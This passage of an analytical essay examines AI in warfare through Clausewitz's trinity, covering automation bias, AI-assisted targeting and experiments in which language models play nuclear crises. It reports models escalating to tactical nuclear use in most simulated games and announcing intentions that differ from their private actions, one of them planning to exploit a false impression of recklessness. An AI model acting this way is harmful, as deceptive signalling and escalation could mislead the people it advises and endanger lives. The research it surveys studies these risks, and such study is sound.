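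The evidence on more autonomous machines is thinner. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* found that robots had no significant effect on Russian public support for a hypothetical intervention. Other researchers have asked whether people approve of autonomous weapons, rather than whether they approve of a war. *Algorithmic Aversion?* found that Americans' attitudes depended significantly on whether they thought such weapons made more errors than human-operated ones. In an experiment summarised in Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Ondřej Rosendorf and colleagues found that people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China reacted similarly to information about targeting risks. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

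So there is little evidence that taking soldiers out of danger makes the public much keener to start a war. Hoffman's fear of long wars is harder to dismiss, because these experiments measured people's first reaction to a planned operation. Walsh and Schulzke recount John Mueller's finding that American support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell as casualties rose, steeply at first and then more slowly. In a war fought by machines, casualties would not put that pressure on a government to stop.

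Leaders may also feel freer to use force even if public opinion stays the same. Walsh and Schulzke cite research suggesting that American officials underestimate voters' willingness to accept casualties. RAND says autonomous weapons might make war more likely by improving the prospects of success, lowering the economic cost or increasing the political benefits. Any of these could give a government its own reason to fight, even if the public had not changed its mind.

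### Judgement that nobody practises

Alloui-Cros and Hoffman both expected AI to improve command judgement. Hoffman predicted a "cyber d'oeil" that would add machine analysis to a commander's intuition. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Squaring Clausewitz's Trinity in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, Hoffman later suggested that machine calculation might one day deserve recognition as a new element of war.

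Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, think reliance on AI will weaken officers' *coup d'œil*. This skill needs some talent, but officers develop it by making their own decisions in confusing situations. An officer who habitually accepts a machine's recommendation gets less practice. The harm therefore builds up over a career, and may be worst among officers who have never commanded without AI.

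Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat cite research in which people in high-stakes settings accepted automated recommendations 60 to 80% of the time, even when the recommendations were demonstrably wrong. The rate must depend considerably on the task and on how obvious the error is. But a rate anywhere near that would undermine Alloui-Cros's condition, because a commander could keep the right to refuse and hardly ever use it. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* similarly argues that systems which lighten people's mental load also encourage them to hand over too much of their judgement.

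Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, gives Stanislav Petrov as an example of the kind of person people hope to have in charge. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning computer detected what looked like an American missile launch. Petrov, the officer who saw the warning, correctly judged it to be false and did not alert his superiors. An officer used to trusting the computer might have passed the warning on.

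Brittain-Hale and Soldaat's other worry about judgement is "algorithmic monoculture", in which many commanders rely on similar AI systems and so get similar advice. Suppose three headquarters each have a one-in-ten chance of falling for an enemy deception. If their mistakes are independent, all three will be fooled one time in a thousand. If they all follow the same model and it makes the same mistake for each, all three will be fooled one time in ten. The risk for real headquarters would be somewhere in between, but an enemy who found a trick that worked on the model could use it against everyone. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat also warn that designers can build political choices into a system where commanders do not see them. This concerns reason more than chance. For example, a designer might decide how certain the system must be before it labels someone a combatant.

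Judgement can also grow dull without AI. The Prussian generals of 1806 were stale long before computers existed, and armies have long taught their officers to think alike. A machine's help need not make people worse, either. The chess players Alloui-Cros describes learned from AlphaZero, though they still had to play their own games without it. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat want armies to preserve a similar independence by making commanders record their reasoning, training staff to challenge the machine and keeping a way to work when it is unavailable.

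Even if these measures failed, chance would remain, as it would for an army that fought by fixed drill. Hoffman expected AI to reduce the friction that comes from tired and frightened people, and to add new kinds from failing software, corrupted data and machines that learn something nobody intended. People may lose their skill in responding to chance and friction, and an army that wins more battles by following a machine may hardly notice the loss until the machine fails in an unfamiliar situation.

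## What experiments and military use show about passion, chance and reason

### Fear of loss in language models

In 2018 Payne predicted that AI would favour the attacker, partly because machines would not share the human fear of loss. In 2025 Payne tested that assumption on five language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using stories in which every option had the same average payoff.

In one story, the model coaches a team with two minutes left in a championship game. It can control the tempo and gain half a point for certain, attack for a 50% chance of one point, or launch an all-out blitz for a 25% chance of two. Each option's expected value, its gain multiplied by its probability, is half a point, so a coach who cared only about the average result over many tries would have no reason to prefer any of them. When the game was tied, the models controlled the tempo 88.8% of the time.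 When the team was 15 points behind and the options offered the same chances of preventing opponent points instead of gaining points, they chose the blitz 85.6% of the time.

This was the largest effect in the study, but the two versions differ in more than their wording. A safe half point is of little use to a coach who is 15 points down, and GPT-4o gave much the same reason for gambling. The border dispute is a fairer test. In both versions a rival has occupied a disputed frontier region, and the leader can negotiate for half of it, match the rival's forces or launch a full military operation. The models chose to match the rival's forces in 74.8% of cases in the version about losing the nation's own territory, and in 32.5% in the version about an opportunity to gain some. They chose the riskiest option only once in more than 700 decisions across the three geopolitical stories in English.

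A story about careers reversed the effect. The models took the safe job 87.2% of the time when their field was in decline, but only 41.6% when they had a chance to advance. Payne also gave GPT-4o and o3, another OpenAI model, the same odds in mathematical symbols with no story. In nearly every trial, they rated the options equally good. He concludes that models pick up the bias from how people write about particular situations. The mathematical test may have been easier than it looks, though, because in the solutions he reproduces, o3 uses a formula that already treats a loss as no worse than an equal gain.

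So Payne's earlier premise was wrong, at least for models that learn from human writing. A model advising a government that thinks it is losing land may push it to take risks, as a frightened human adviser might. This is still far from passion in Clausewitz's sense, because the models reproduced one effect of fear on people's choices and the test did not involve hatred of an enemy.

A later study, *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026), complicates the result. It had 20 models and 360 American participants choose between pairs of gambles. Reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem before answering, chose almost the same way whether the gamble involved gains or losses. Conversational models changed their choices a great deal, more than the human participants did. Ge and colleagues compared versions of the same open models and traced the difference mainly to training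 in mathematical reasoning.

Payne found no such divide. In his study, the reasoning model o3 correctly worked out the expected values in about 85% of its military decisions, yet it still took more risks in the loss versions of the border and maritime crises. The results probably differ because the two studies described the choices differently. Ge and colleagues used plain sums of money, which are close to the mathematical wording that removed the effect for Payne, whereas his models read about sovereignty and occupied territory. Training in reasoning may remove the bias when a choice is presented as an explicit gamble, but not when it is part of a story about a border.

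### Nuclear crises played by machines

In February 2026 Payne published a much longer experiment, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear powers through a crisis. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each side assessed the situation and forecast the other's next move. It then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

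Tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, were used in 20 of the 21 games (95%). In the other game, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns, and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, however badly it was losing. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. Counting by game makes the violence look more constant than it was. According to *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique posted on LessWrong, Payne's own chart shows that no model used tactical nuclear weapons or anything worse in more than 11% of its actions.

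No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and many scholars credit a taboo. Payne suggests two reasons the taboo seemed so weak in his games. First, it depends partly on fear. Kennedy and Khrushchev were frightened in 1962, and people recoil from the images of Hiroshima, while a model reasons about such weapons in the abstract. Second, human restraint may be weaker than it looks. The record covers only 80 years and only crises that ended without nuclear use, so the taboo might break under pressure that no leader has yet faced. If so, the games are weak evidence that machines lack a restraint humans have.

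A model may inherit some of the nuclear taboo without feeling fear. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine models whether a nuclear-armed state should strike an opponent that could not retaliate, in a prompt that never mentioned civilians or morality. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of the English runs and in none of the Japanese ones, where it often mentioned the human cost in its reasoning. In a follow-up with an English prompt, it launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and in 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Some restraint therefore seems to be present in language, as the fear of loss is. But five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs whatever the language.

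Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, also propose an explanation based on language, but a different one. Strategists have written far more about threats and resolve than about how to back down or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and keep their doubts private. A model trained on published texts would therefore learn a distorted picture. Panda and Reddie add that games between models provide evidence about models, not about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis.

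The rules of Payne's games may matter as much as the training. Whichever side took the more escalatory action generally gained territory, in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. Under those rules, a concession had an obvious drawback and few benefits. Payne also wrote the leaders' temperaments, loosely following the early Cold War. The president was cautious and worried about his image, and the rival premier was unpredictable and tolerant of risk. When Gemini called its unpredictable reputation a strategic asset, it was partly repeating its briefing. Payne answers that the models kept their distinctive habits when they swapped sides. This is good evidence that the models differ, but the roles and the scoring could still have made all of them more aggressive.

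*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game in which two nuclear powers argued over a border and the models set their own aims. The models found ways out of the crisis, even after one side, Red, received new tactical nuclear weapons. Then League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear war followed. They do not claim to know which difference mattered, because they ran each version only a few times and let the models write their own moves, whereas Payne's models chose from a menu.

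Models were less aggressive in the largest test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which put 76 crisis scenarios to eight models, including GPT-5.2 and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers and threatening to use them in 8 to 22%. GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the larger experiments. It launched in at least 93% of Touchent's runs, where the prompt said its leaders expected it to win, and almost never in Jensen's scenarios, which had no winner. The experiments differ in many other ways, but how readily a model chooses nuclear weapons clearly depends a great deal on the goal it is given.

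These experiments can provide little evidence about passion among the people, where Clausewitz mainly placed it. The fictional states had leaders and arsenals, but no angry public that could push a leader to fight on or refuse to fight.

### Accidents in the rules and accidents in the answers

Payne programmed accidents into his games, so their occurrence in 86% of the games is not evidence for what Clausewitz wrote about friction. Payne nonetheless considers the games a striking confirmation of it. Whenever a model chose an action at the nuclear level, the program had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with one up to three steps more violent. If a game contains 20 such actions and each has a 10% chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Human players who took as many nuclear-level actions would have had accidents in about the same share of games.

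The models' responses to the accidents are more informative. Only the side that had an accident knew it was unintended. After its own accident, Claude expressed concern that it had revealed its reluctance to escalate on purpose, while Gemini planned to exploit the impression that it was more reckless than it was. Clausewitz wanted commanders, among other things, to turn unexpected events to their advantage, so the models showed at least some of the judgement that chance requires.

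The LessWrong critique points out that the 46 accidents could only escalate the conflict. They also caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. Both times, an accident escalated a less severe action that GPT-5.2 had chosen, and the game ended before anyone could explain or apologise. Payne's design left out real friction that delays orders or keeps attacks from starting, which in a crisis might give both sides time to think.

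Jensen and colleagues found an unintended source of chance in the models' own answers. They asked every question five times, shuffling the order of the options and using a setting that lets a model's answers vary. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of them, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. A commander who consulted such a model twice could get very different advice without knowing why. Human advisers are inconsistent too, and the study has no human answers for comparison, so it cannot show that models are less consistent than people.

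### Restraint, deadlines and political purpose

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of eight with a deadline. Without a deadline, it held back even when it detected that it was losing ground and that its opponents were exploiting its restraint. When the deadline made defeat certain, it resorted to nuclear threats and strikes, though it still tried to limit the strikes to military targets.

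Payne suspects this comes from a stage of training in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Such training might teach it to avoid violence until restraint means certain defeat. He admits nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this. The sample is also only four games, and a player with an even chance in each would lose all four about one time in sixteen. Only particular scenarios had deadlines, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed.

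If Payne is right, a government that uses a model also gets the preferences that a company trained into the model. This worsens the principal–agent problem, because those preferences may change how the model pursues the government's aims and then give way under pressure. Tests in calm conditions would not show that they give way.

GPT-5.2's restraint was not necessarily bad policy. The game counted territory, whereas a real government might accept losing some territory to avoid a nuclear war, and Clausewitz expected states to limit their effort when the stakes were small. In the game run by League and Dawson, by contrast, Red escalated once people had given it a political aim with no limit on what the aim was worth. Their instruction supplied reason in Clausewitz's sense, but it was badly drafted.

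### The Nellis planning trial

Armed forces already use AI to prepare plans. In 2025 the Shadow Operations Center-Nellis, a US Air Force unit, hosted a trial in which seven teams tested planning tools with American, Canadian and British operators. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account by Henley, reports that the tools produced plans in under a minute and that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable. It reports that people typically took about 19 minutes and that 48% of their plans were viable.

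The comparison is between the best machine and typical people. Richards and Arrington (2026), in *The Machine Staff*, add that the 97% came from a single company, which had cleaned and organised the data before giving its software the problem, and that the trial lasted only two weeks. The simulation could not fully include the weather, so people added its effects by hand. One operator described some of the results as "about 80% solutions" that gave planners a good start. "Viable" meant that a plan could work with the fuel and forces available, which is a lower standard than beating an enemy who adapts.

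The colonel in charge of developing the tools infers from this that AI could make battlefield decisions much faster and more accurate. Richards and Arrington infer that headquarters could become smaller and harder to find, but warn that a small staff may not cope when the network fails or a key officer is lost. The trial showed only that AI can quickly list workable options for people to choose from. That could help a good commander, though officers would get less practice at planning.

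### AI in the air war against Iran

The United States went further in its war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026 and stopped on 8 April. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reports that AI tools combined intelligence, helped rank targets and put together strike packages, and that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets.

In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, an August 2026 essay for the magazine Noema, the defence analyst John Arquilla argues that this speed achieved little. On the first day, a strike killed 150 people, 120 of them children, at an elementary school next to a Revolutionary Guard facility. Arquilla reports that AI was blamed for using data from before the school opened a decade ago. People approved the strike, but nobody checked recent satellite images. He does not say who traced the error, and an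 out-of-date file could also have misled a targeting staff without AI.

Arquilla also notes that American forces hit about 500 targets a day in the opening weeks, and calculates that this left just under three minutes to consider each. That figure is correct only if people reviewed the targets one at a time, around the clock. Ten teams working in parallel would have had nearly half an hour for each. Arquilla infers that people tend to defer to the machine, as he believes Israeli officers did in Gaza. The school strike is consistent with that, but equally consistent with haste or poor records.

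The political result is clearer. Foreign Affairs' *Losing the War of the Future* (2026) reported in June that the Iranian regime was still in place and still tightly controlled the Strait of Hormuz. Arquilla concludes that AI cannot make strategic bombing win wars. His best evidence, which predates AI, is that far heavier bombing failed to bring victory in Korea or Vietnam. AI can help an air force find and hit targets sooner, but someone still has to make the policy judgement about whether destroying them will make the enemy give in.

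Arquilla thinks AI has done more for tactics. In Ukraine, one operator may guide several drones towards the fighting and pick out targets, then leave the final attack to AI, which can complete it even when Russian jamming cuts the radio link. This overcomes an important source of friction, but nobody can call the drone back once the link is gone.
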